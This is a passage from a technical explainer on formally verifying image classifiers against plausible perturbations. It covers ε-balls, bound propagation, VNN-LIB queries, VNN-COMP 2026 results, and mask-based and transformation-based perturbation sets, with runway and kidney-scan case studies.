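# Confining neural network verification to plausible changes in an image: masks, transformations and data distributions

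## What neural network verification proves about an image

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that proves statements about how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs. Its methods come from program verification, an older field that proves software does what its developers intended. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label, because they are fragile. For many of them, someone can change a correctly labeled picture by amounts too small to see and get a different label. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Testing can find some adversarial examples, but it shows only how the network behaves on the pictures tested. A proof covers every picture in a specified set, but only those, so its value depends on which pictures the set contains.

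Neural network verification proves narrow properties that can be defined mathematically. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the network's answer. Verification cannot prove that a network recognises cats because, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, there is no mathematical definition of a cat picture, which is why people train networks for the task.

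### Scores, margins and local robustness

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, consists of grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a vector $x$ of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). From these the classifier computes one score per class, $F_1(x), \dots, F_C(x)$. The usual name for these scores is logits. A last step called softmax often turns them into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so a verifier can ignore it. The label is the class with the highest score:

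$$f(x) = \arg\max_i F_i(x).$$

The margin is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's, or $F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x)$, where $y$ is the winning class. If a picture of a 7 scores 6.1 for "7", 4.8 for "1" and lower for every other digit, the margin is 1.3. The label stays "7" as long as the score for "7" is the highest.

Local robustness makes "small changes" exact. In the form that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give for a general distance, and with the distance most common for images, a classifier is ε-robust at $x$ if

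$$\text{for all } x': \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

$\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single pixel. The images $x'$ that satisfy the condition form the ε-ball around $x$. This ball is a box, because each pixel $i$ may take any value from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ regardless of the other pixels. To prove the property, a verifier shows that the smallest value of the margin $F_y(x') - F_j(x')$ over the box is above zero for every rival class $j$.

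The formula doesn't include the image's true label, so if the network classifies a 7 as a 1, the proof can establish only that it classifies every image in the box as a 1. Brau and colleagues therefore measure a network by its robust accuracy, the probability that it classifies an image correctly and is ε-robust at that image.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

No program can try every image in a box with 784 dimensions, so verifiers pass the whole box through the network at once. The simplest method is interval propagation, in which each pixel starts as a range and each neuron turns the ranges it receives into a range for its own output. Albarghouthi gives the example of a neuron that computes $2x_1 + x_2$. If $x_1$ lies in [0, 1] and $x_2$ in [2, 3], the output lies between 2·0 + 2 = 2 and 2·1 + 3 = 5. Most image networks then apply a ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, which leaves [2,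 5] unchanged. This continues layer by layer up to the scores. If the lowest margin these ranges allow is positive, the proof is complete.

Interval propagation takes little compute, but its bounds are often far too wide because it drops every relation between neurons. For example, a network that computes $x$ and $-x$ and adds them always outputs 0, but on the input range [0, 1] interval propagation returns [−1, 1] because it bounds the two summands separately. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

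Linear bound propagation keeps some of the relations. It encloses each neuron between linear functions of earlier values, so that terms such as $x$ and $-x$ can cancel. Only the ReLU causes trouble, and only where its input range $[l, u]$ straddles zero, because there the function has a bend. Albarghouthi derives two parallel lines that enclose it:

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \lambda z + u(1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}.$$

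A toy example shows how much the linear bound helps. Let $z$ range over [−1, 1], let $h = \max(0, z)$, and let the margin be $0.1 + h - 0.8z$. The true minimum is 0.1, at $z = 0$, so the property holds. Interval propagation uses $h \ge 0$ and $-0.8z \ge -0.8$ to get a lower bound of −0.7, which is too low to prove the property. The linear bound has $\lambda = 0.5$, so $h \ge 0.5z$ and the margin is at least $0.1 - 0.3z$, hence at least −0.2. This is tighter but still negative, so it doesn't prove the property either.

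Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem at the ReLU's bend and bounding each piece separately. For $z \ge 0$ the ReLU is $z$, and the margin is $0.1 + 0.2z$. For $z \le 0$ the ReLU is 0, and the margin is $0.1 - 0.8z$. The margin is at least 0.1 on both pieces, which together cover every possible $z$.

(In this example a cleverer line would have avoided the cut. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound on the ReLU, and slope 0.8 gives a margin of at least 0.1 straight away. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a description of α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, which tunes its bounds by gradient ascent and combines this with branch and bound.)

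The problem with cutting is that $k$ straddling neurons can produce $2^k$ pieces, although many drop out as soon as their bound turns positive. When a network has few inputs, cutting the input box instead of the neurons can work better. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, cuts the input box on small networks and the neurons on larger ReLU networks. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no choice of cuts removes the worst case.

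Many verifiers also run an attack, typically projected gradient descent, which steps through the box in the direction that shrinks the margin fastest. If the attack finds an image that the network labels differently, that image is a counterexample and the run ends. A run can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample or "unknown", which usually means that the verifier ran out of time or its bounds stayed too loose.

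A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. PyRAT's developers claim completeness in this sense for ReLU networks in the previous year's report, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Soundness matters more than completeness, because an incomplete tool only answers "unknown" more often, while an unsound one can declare a false property proved. SobolBox, another competition entry, estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled and optimised points, so the true range may be wider. Its author describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", so they are not certificates in the sense used here.

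### Writing the property down

Every such property has two parts. The precondition fixes which inputs count, and the postcondition fixes what must hold for the outputs. Albarghouthi writes robustness around an original image $c$ like this:

$$\{\,|x - c| \le 0.1\,\}\quad r_1 \leftarrow f(x),\; r_2 \leftarrow f(c)\quad \{\,\mathrm{class}(r_1) = \mathrm{class}(r_2)\,\}$$

This means that any image $x$ whose pixels each lie within 0.1 of their counterparts in $c$ gets the same label as $c$. The same scheme applies outside vision. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) use a cruise-control network as their example in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. The precondition gives ranges for the car's speed, its speed relative to the vehicle ahead and the distance between them, and the postcondition requires the suggested acceleration to stay within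 the limits of a production controller.

That work describes VNN-LIB, the common file format for these problems. The network comes as an ONNX file, a widespread format for exchanging trained models, and the property comes as a list of logical assertions. In competition use, the list describes a counterexample. The precondition appears as it stands and the postcondition appears negated. Take a 28 × 28 picture of a 7 whose top-left pixel has the value 0.40, and let ε be 0.05. Leaving out the line with the version number, a query in VNN-LIB 2.0 has this shape:

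```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,28,28])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,10]))

; the precondition: two bounds for each of the 784 pixels
(assert (and (>= X[0,0,0] 0.35) (<= X[0,0,0] 0.45)))
; ... 783 more lines of this kind

; the negated postcondition: some other digit scores at least as high as 7
(assert (or (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,7])
            (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,7])
            ; ... and so on for the remaining digits
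            (>= Y[0,9] Y[0,7])))
```

The verifier searches for values of X that satisfy all the assertions, with Y computed by the network. If it finds such values, they form a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the query is unsatisfiable and the network is robust on that box.

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format had no formal grammar, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that different solvers came to accept incompatible variants of it. Users also could not specify number types, which matters because networks run in finite-precision arithmetic while many verifiers reason about real numbers. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced version 2.0 in December 2025, with a grammar, a formal semantics, explicit number types, and support for several networks and for hidden layers in one query.

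The format gives each pixel its own line, which matters more for images than any of these features. A query can use a different interval width on each of the 784 lines, and setting both bounds on a line to 0.40 fixes that pixel at 0.40.

### Where the ε-ball fits images badly

Most image benchmarks nevertheless use the same width for every pixel, which has several advantages. A single number, ε, defines the set, so researchers can compare networks at equal ε. The definition doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so it works for both digits and road signs. The set is also a box, the shape interval propagation starts from, so the first step loses no precision. Typical values of ε are small. The 2026 competition used 1/255, one step of an 8-bit pixel, for its vision transformers, and 2/255 and 8/255 for some of its networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

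Albarghouthi introduces the condition $|x - c| \le 0.1$ as a statement about brightness, but the box it defines lets each pixel change independently, while a change in brightness shifts them all together. In a greyscale 28 × 28 image with 8-bit pixels, none of them close to pure black or white, an ε of 8/255 gives each pixel 17 permitted values. A uniform change of brightness can therefore produce 17 different images. The box contains $17^{784}$, or about $10^{965}$. Nearly all of them show the original under faint static, and counterexamples from such a box tend to look like static too.

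The box is also too small to include some plausible changes. Another of Albarghouthi's examples is a handwritten 7 with a stray dot in the corner, perhaps a drip of ink. The dot changes a few pixels from black to white, a change of 1 on the scale from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.1 excludes that picture, and an ε large enough to include it also includes every other possible picture, even static. Much the same is true of a sticker on a road sign, or of a camera shifted sideways by one pixel, since the shift changes pixel values at a sharp edge by the full contrast of the edge.

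An ε-ball also allows every pixel to change by the same amount. When a verifier checks an image of a road sign, the sky behind the sign can vary as much as the digits on its face, even if the engineer is only worried about dirt on the sign. Albarghouthi is among those in the field who hold that "specification is harder than verification", and images support this view. Describing the set of pictures that a particular camera might deliver takes more thought than writing down an ε-ball.

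### Three ways to change the set

One remedy stays with pixels but chooses among them: a mask, an array the size of the image, marks which pixels may change and, if graded, by how much. Another gives up independent pixels and describes a real process such as blur, rotation or a change of lighting, which a few numbers control. It is also possible to learn the set from data, by training a generative model that turns points in a small latent space into realistic images and letting the verifier range over those points. All of these, and the ε-ball as well, fit one formula:

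$$\text{for all } \theta \in \Theta: \quad f(g(x, \theta)) = f(x).$$

Here $\theta$ is whatever may vary, $\Theta$ is its permitted range, and $g$ is the recipe that turns the original image and a choice of $\theta$ into a changed image. For a 28 × 28 picture:

| Perturbation set | $g(x, \theta)$ | Numbers free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| ε-ball | $x + \theta$, each $\theta_i$ in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ | 784 |
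| Mask $m$ over a 10 × 10 patch | $x + m \odot \theta$ (pixel by pixel) | 100 |
| Uniform brightness | $x + \theta$, the same $\theta$ for every pixel | 1 |
| Generative model $G$ | $G(x, \theta)$, $\theta$ in the latent space | 8, in one competition benchmark |

Existing tools can check this formula if $g$ consists of operations they support. In that case, $g$ goes in front of the classifier as extra layers, and $\theta$ becomes the input. The competition benchmark dist_shift does this with a generative model that has learned to shear handwritten digits and feeds an MNIST classifier. Of the 792 inputs, 784 hold the fixed image and eight are free to vary. Six tools solved all 72 instances in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. MetaRoom starts from a moving camera in an indoor scene, but its competition version reduces the movement to a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. These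 bounds again form a box, with sides of unequal length. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances, for movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, is the best guide to the state of the field. The results of its seventh edition were presented in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks, and a further six benchmarks formed an extended track. The two tracks had 3,618 instances in total, each made up of one network, one property and one time limit. Kaulen and colleagues reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks for the year before. In 2026, tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total in the regular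 track.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 and drew no penalties. Its two developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT followed at 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT at 1,725.5. The leading method was the one described above, linear bound propagation inside branch and bound, running on graphics processors.

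The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. But size alone does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of their 200 instances at ε = 1/255. On residual networks with a few million parameters, the best results were 160 of 200 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 178 of 200 for TinyImageNet (200 classes). These rates understate what the tools can do on an average image, because the proposers had removed the instances that a basic method could prove.

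The tool ACT returned a proof for all 200 transformer instances, far more than any other tool. However, the benchmark's proposers had filtered out nearly every image for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also drew ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its perfect score may be genuine, but this benchmark cannot confirm that.

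Verification was even harder for three networks with binary weights that classify German traffic signs. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remained unresolved.

The competition is also moving to version 2.0 of its file format, VNN-LIB. Every regular benchmark came with a 2.0 version, four of the six extended ones came only in 2.0, and the organisers aim to drop 1.0 next year.

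Training can make networks easier to verify, but it lowers their accuracy. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained classifiers to be verifiable and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the runs timed out. The smaller CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 classified 83.54% of the images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.04% as both correct and robust. With the same architecture and ε = 8/255, those figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. Some of the accuracy was presumably lost because the networks were trained to resist static that no camera would produce, and a better-chosen set of allowed changes might recover part of it.

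## Deciding which changes to an image are plausible

Choosing a better set than the ε-ball first requires deciding what can change in the images the network will receive, where in the image, by how much, and whether the correct label stays the same. The answers have to come from people who know the camera, the scanner or the road. A verifier does not check whether the set is realistic, so a poor choice will not show up in the proof.

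### Listing what can change

A first list of plausible changes tends to be short. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) reports that the organisers of a 2017 competition started with blur, exposure, rain and snow, then added dirty lenses, shadow, haze, noise, lost colour and codec errors after discussions with a signal-processing committee. Earlier datasets from real traffic already included all of these conditions except snow, so looking through existing images would also have found most of them.

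A checklist is more systematic. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,470 hazards for computer vision that covers every stage from the light source, through the air, the object and the camera, to the algorithm. They kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image can represent, then checked 50 ready-made image transformations against them and found that 45 matched a hazard. The checklist therefore rules out few of the transformations, and is more useful for finding hazards that none of them covers.

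For car cameras, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, sort the causes of bad images into five groups: differences between individual cameras, ageing, use (scratches, dirt, knocks), environment, and interaction with the rest of the car, such as distortion by the windscreen. For each cause they ask whether it alters the intensity of pixels or their position. The answer largely determines the kind of set to verify, since a mask can express a change of intensity, while a misaligned lens moves the whole picture and needs a transformation. They also note which causes occur together. After contradictory combinations are excluded, the five groups contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, which multiply to about 80 million. That is too many to verify, and the paper, a proposal with illustrative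 expert judgments, leaves the choice among them to future work.

### Natural variation and deliberate attack

The same inventory lists malicious attacks among the interactions with the rest of the car, next to windscreen distortion and an unstable power supply. This grouping doesn't help in choosing a set of plausible changes. Dusk, rain and sensor noise occur regardless of the network. One can measure how often they occur and how strong they get, and they usually change many pixels together, in a pattern that a few numbers can describe. An attacker, by contrast, looks for the worst image they can physically produce, so that ability sets the bound and frequencies are irrelevant.

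Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the usual attack scenarios in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes less skill than designing a subtle sticker and works against any network. At a checkpoint that admits only listed people, a good prosthetic disguise fools both the guard and the camera, while specially printed glasses fool only the camera. They found no compelling case in which an attacker needed the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original. The small ε-ball is therefore a poor model of attacks as well as of natural variation.

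Letting pixels vary independently makes sense for a sticker, because whoever prints it chooses the colour of every point. A set for sticker attacks should allow any printable value inside the patch, at every position the attacker can reach. A set for mud that allowed the same freedom would include intricate patterns that mud never forms, so an engineer concerned with both needs two sets and two results. The early literature often failed to separate attacks from natural changes. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) argued for replacing arbitrary pixel changes with rotation, blur and lighting, but presented these as the capabilities of an attacker, even though few attackers can control daylight.

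### Three tests for a candidate set

A candidate set should pass three tests:

- **Plausibility:** every image in it could occur.
- **Label:** every image in it keeps the correct label of the original.
- **Coverage:** no important real variation is missing.

The consequences differ greatly depending on which test a set fails. If the set contains impossible images, a proof still holds for all the possible ones. The impossible images matter only when the proof fails, because the counterexample may be one that no camera would ever produce. If the set leaves out a plausible condition such as fog, the proof is valid but doesn't cover that condition, and the network may still fail there without warning. If the set includes images whose correct label has changed, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify them, because it shows that the network gives them the original label.

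*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that had been proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under every change up to ε = 0.4. The team altered digits within that bound so that people would read a different digit. An automated method succeeded on 37 of 100 images. One team member then edited 50 images by hand, and 88% of those changed their label for human readers. The network agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep giving the original digit even when the change had turned the image into a different one.

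Using a better distance does not solve the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct a distance that always ranks images with the same label as closer than images with another label as it is to construct a perfect classifier. People therefore need to look at samples to apply the label test, especially samples at the extremes of the set.

Coverage is easier to check, given pairs of real pictures. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, take an original $x$ and a real changed version $\tilde{x}$, say the same sign clean and dirty, and ask whether the set $S(x)$ contains a close match:

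$$\text{there is an } x' \in S(x) \text{ with } d(x', \tilde{x}) \le \delta.$$

Here $d$ is a distance such as mean squared error, and $\delta$ is the acceptable error. An ε-ball meets this condition with zero error once ε is large enough, so coverage alone is not a good enough reason to choose a set. For sets that come with a probability distribution, Wong and Kolter add a second criterion, that real changes should be likely under the distribution. This tends to favor plausible changes, because a distribution spread over static leaves little probability for anything else.

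The tests conflict because coverage requires a larger set, while the other two usually require a smaller one. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) lists dense foliage across a sign among the severe conditions that road inspectors should look for. Since this happens on real roads, a set with good coverage must include it, but no reader could supply the label once the leaves hide the number. It makes sense to split the requirement, so that the network must keep its answer while people can still read the sign, and should do something else, such as report low confidence, when they can't.

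Plausibility and coverage also conflict because verifiers work best with simple shapes. The smallest box that contains every image a moving camera can produce also contains many that no movement produces. If the label stays correct throughout the box, verifying the whole box is the safer choice, because the proof also covers the real images.

### Airbus's runway classifier

Airbus recorded video on 400 flights over two years for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) uses this footage to study a prototype that identifies objects while the aircraft taxis. Airbus will not use this network in its products. The images are greyscale crops of 224 × 224 pixels, centred on one object and reduced to 32 × 32. A feedforward network with about 8,000 ReLUs sorts them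 into aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative", meaning no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the team checked those 1,145 with the verifier Marabou.

They tried changes in noise, brightness and contrast. For noise, they used the ordinary ε-ball, with ε up to 0.2. The brightness change added the same number $b$ to every pixel, with $|b| \le \beta$ and β up to 0.5. The contrast change replaced each pixel $x_i$ with $\mu + c\,(x_i - \mu)$, where μ = 0.2585 is a fixed mean pixel value and $c$ may differ from 1 by at most γ, with γ up to 0.9. An extra input layer turned the brightness and contrast queries into a form that Marabou accepts.

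Since a proof for a large bound covers all smaller ones, and a counterexample for a small bound holds for all larger ones, the team could deduce about 60% of the answers without running the verifier. The time limit was 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours per image. For noise and brightness, 1,097 images finished within these limits.

| Change | Bound | Proved robust | Counterexample | Unresolved |
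|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness | β = 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | β = 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. This is almost inevitable at equal bounds, because noise with ε = 0.1 permits a uniform shift of 0.1, so any image robust to that noise is also robust to that shift. Comparing unequal bounds is more informative. A brightness change ten times as large as the noise left 958 images provably robust, while the noise left at most 772, counting every unresolved case as robust.

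The team chose these changes because they are common and because weather, time of day and scenery make brightness and contrast hard to predict. They were reassured that the weakness was to sensor noise, which seemed more manageable because engineers can filter it and monitor the camera. They also checked noise and brightness together, but left brightness combined with contrast, larger networks and sharper images to later work. The study does not cover fog, rain on the lens, motion blur, partly hidden vehicles or changes of viewpoint. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) has since examined changes of camera pose for a different runway classifier, also at 32 × 32 pixels.

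The outer bounds look doubtful under the three tests. They are round numbers, and the paper does not tie them to the flight footage. The brightness encoding adds its shift without clipping, so a pixel at 0.7 can reach 1.2, which is brighter than white. At γ = 0.9 the contrast can fall to a tenth of its original value, and it is far from clear that an annotator would still find a person in a 32 × 32 image with so little contrast. Many of the 901 counterexamples at γ = 0.9 may therefore not count as network errors.

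### Kidney segmentation

The same questions arise for medical images, but with a different kind of output. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, presented at Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design (FMCAD), Stuart and Duggirala (2025) studied a network that labels each voxel, the 3D counterpart of a pixel, in a scan as kidney or background. The network is a U-Net, a standard design for this task that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. They trained it on 30 cases from the public KITS data, with the scans reduced from 128 to 32 voxels per side. Even at that size, the network has 32,768 output labels and about 460,000 ReLU operations.

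They measure fragility, which is the number of voxels whose label can change under the perturbation, divided by the number the network labels as kidney in the unchanged scan. Because the comparison is with the network's own output, fragility measures stability, not agreement with a radiologist. Their method passes a set of scans through the network at once. It represents the set as one fixed scan plus adjustable multiples of other arrays, and slightly overestimates the set at each ReLU.

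Three kinds of change went into the experiment. "Darkening" selects voxels above an intensity threshold, on a scale from 0 to 255. Beam hardening is a real artefact of X-ray imaging, known since the 1970s, which makes the centre of a scan look darker than its edges. A patch sets a few voxels at one fixed location to between 100 and 102. The results for three scans were:

| Change | Fragility | Running time |
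|---|---|---|
| Darkening, voxels above 240 | 0 to 0.012 | about 1 hour or less |
| Darkening, voxels above 200 | 0.024 to 0.03 | 1 to 15 hours |
| Beam hardening, centre darker by 50–51, one layer | 0.11, 0.19, 0.33 | 15 to 84 hours |
| Beam hardening, centre darker by 50–150, several layers | none | out of memory |
| Patch, size 1 | 0.006 to 0.024 | about 45 minutes |
| Patch, size 3 | 0.17, 0.28, 0.20 | 18 to 159 hours |
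| Patch, size 5 | none | unfinished after a week |

The fractions are approximate. The number of kidney voxels in the unchanged scan should be the same in every experiment, but for one scan it ranges from 125 to 152.

Stuart and Duggirala wanted to show that their method handles both the noise models customary in verification and beam hardening, which radiologists would recognise. The darkening is much less realistic than its name suggests. In their worked example, a voxel of intensity 200 ends up between 0 and 1, so the brightest voxels turn almost black, and it is hard to think of a scanner fault that does this. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses changes of 5/255. It also checks medical segmentation, which weakens the FMCAD paper's claim to be the first.

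The beam-hardening result has the opposite problem. Beam hardening does occur in real scans, but the permitted range is only one unit wide, so the set is barely more than a single altered scan. An ordinary test run would probably have revealed most of the damage. A proof would have added something over the wider range, but that computation ran out of memory. The study also leaves out patient movement, metal implants and differences between hospitals' equipment, although it cites a pneumonia detector that may do much worse on another hospital's images. It estimates that full clinical resolution, 512 voxels per side, would need a method at least a thousand times as efficient.

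### Who can supply the bound

Both studies chose their bounds largely by hand. It would be sensible to measure noise on the images the network receives, since a sensor's data sheet describes the raw signal. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) points out that sharpening, compression and other processing inside the camera distort the noise, and found that its real images had noise of less than half a grey level after processing and downsizing. In the Airbus result, ε = 0.05 allows changes of almost 13 grey levels, although independent noise shrinks by a factor of seven if the reduction from 224 to 32 pixels averages blocks of 7 × 7.

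Annotators can judge how much an image can change before its label is no longer recognizable. Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained a car. On a scale of visual change from 0 to 1, frost began to lower people's accuracy at 0.84 for ImageNet photographs and at 0.61 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, so a limit measured on one set of images does not carry over to another. These thresholds are averages over many pictures, but verification requires the right answer on every picture in the set, so it needs a stricter limit.

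For scans, a medical physicist can estimate the strength of an artefact, and a clinician can judge whether the organ's outline is still visible. The MRI counterpart to beam hardening is the bias field, which *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) describes as a smooth drift in intensity across the anatomy. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tests brain scans with bias fields whose peak swing is 30%, 50% or 80%, and a physicist can compare these percentages with the bias field of a real machine.

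| Image | Source of change | Affected region | Mask or transformation | Who can supply the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign | Dirt, droplets, branches | Parts of the sign face | Mask over the sign | Photographs of signs in service; annotators for legibility |
| Road sign | Sticker (attack) | Any spot within reach | Free pixels in a patch, at every position | Security analyst |
| Runway | Sensor noise | Every pixel | Small ε-ball | Data sheet, checked on final images |
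| Runway | Light and weather | Whole image | Brightness, contrast, haze | Flight footage |
| Runway | Aircraft position and attitude | Whole image | Change of camera pose | Navigation records |
| CT scan | Beam hardening | Centre, fading towards the edges | Smooth darkening | Medical physicist; clinician for the outline |
| MRI scan | Bias field | Whole anatomy | Smooth multiplication of intensity | Scanner measurements; clinician for the outline |
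| Face | Lighting | Whole face | Change of lighting | Paired photographs of the same people |
| Face | Glasses or disguise (attack) | Eye region, or most of the face | Mask with free pixels | Security staff, on what guards would let pass |

The bounds on a perturbation should not depend on the network under test. In *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024) limited each perturbation of railway pictures to the strength at which their network's accuracy fell by about 1%. That avoids trivial failures, such as failing on a blank image, but it is circular, because a more fragile network is tested against weaker perturbations.

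Their experiment also shows why limiting each change separately is not enough. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and true track, from 0 to 1. An optimiser chained six of these individually mild changes and lowered the average overlap by 0.08 on the easiest groups of pictures and by 0.65 on those from night and tunnels. Either the network handles combinations badly or the combinations produce pictures that no train camera would record, and a person has to look at the pictures to tell which.

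## Restricting perturbations to a marked region

Dirt on a road sign changes the face of the sign but not the sky behind it. A mask $m$ builds this restriction into the perturbation set. Its entries lie between 0 and 1, and they replace the single width of the ε-ball with a width for each pixel:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\, m_i \quad \text{for every pixel } i.$$

A pixel with $m_i = 1$ may change by up to ε, and a pixel with $m_i = 0$ keeps its original value. A regional property requires the network to give the same answer for every image these changes allow. If every entry of $m$ is 1, the set of allowed images is the full ε-ball.

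A binary mask contains only zeros and ones, so it is equivalent to a list of the pixels that may change. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines the set this way, listing the features that may change and requiring all others to keep their exact values. A graded mask also uses values in between, which suits a splash of mud that thins out towards its edge. It limits how much each pixel may change, but pixels still vary independently within those limits. A graded mask with its largest values at the centre of a CT scan therefore allows far more than the smooth darkening caused by beam hardening.

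In a colour image, one mask entry usually covers all three colour values of a pixel, so freeing one pixel lets three numbers vary. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which shortens the interval for very dark and very bright pixels.

### A four-pixel example

In an example image of four pixels, every pixel has the value 0.5. Pixels 1 and 2 show the object, and pixels 3 and 4 show the background. A linear classifier computes the margin $w \cdot x + b$ with $w = (2, -1, 0.5, -3)$ and $b = 1.35$. The margin on this image is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 1.5 + 1.35 = 0.6.

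The worst change to a pixel moves it against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\, m_i |w_i|$. The smallest margin over the whole masked set is therefore

$$0.6 - \varepsilon \sum_i m_i |w_i|.$$

The certified radius is the ε at which this expression reaches zero, which is 0.6 divided by the sum. The property holds for every smaller ε.

| Free pixels | $\sum_i m_i \lvert w_i \rvert$ | Certified radius | Smallest margin at ε = 0.15 |
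|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 6.5 | 0.092 | −0.375 |
| Object only (1, 2) | 3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Background only (3, 4) | 3.5 | 0.171 | 0.075 |
| Graded: object at 1, background at 0.25 | 3.875 | 0.155 | 0.019 |

The background has a smaller radius than the object, mostly because of pixel 4, so this classifier is more sensitive to the scene than to the object it should recognise. That would be worrying in a real network. In contrast, *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) found that foreground regions were far more vulnerable to attack than background regions on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Such comparisons are fairest between regions of similar size, because a larger region has more weights to add up.

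Encoding the mask takes no special feature of VNN-LIB, since each pixel has its own bounds anyway. With the object free and ε = 0.15, and again without the version line, the query for the example looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,4])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))   ; Y is the margin

; pixel 1, object: free
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.35))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.65))

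; pixel 3, background: frozen
(assert (>= X[0,2] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[0,2] 0.5))

; ... pixel 2 like pixel 1, pixel 4 like pixel 3

; negated postcondition: the margin is zero or less
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

Indices start at zero, so pixel 1 is `X[0,0]` and pixel 3 is `X[0,2]`. Roy and colleagues also define an equality operator, so `(== X[0,2] 0.5)` would fix pixel 3 at 0.5 in one line. The type `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers.

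A frozen pixel has only one allowed value, so a tool that rounds this value when it writes out a counterexample can produce an input outside the permitted set. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples whose inputs were outside their bounds by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues removed this tolerance for inputs in 2026, because it enlarges the set and can make a true property false.

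### Regional proofs do not add up

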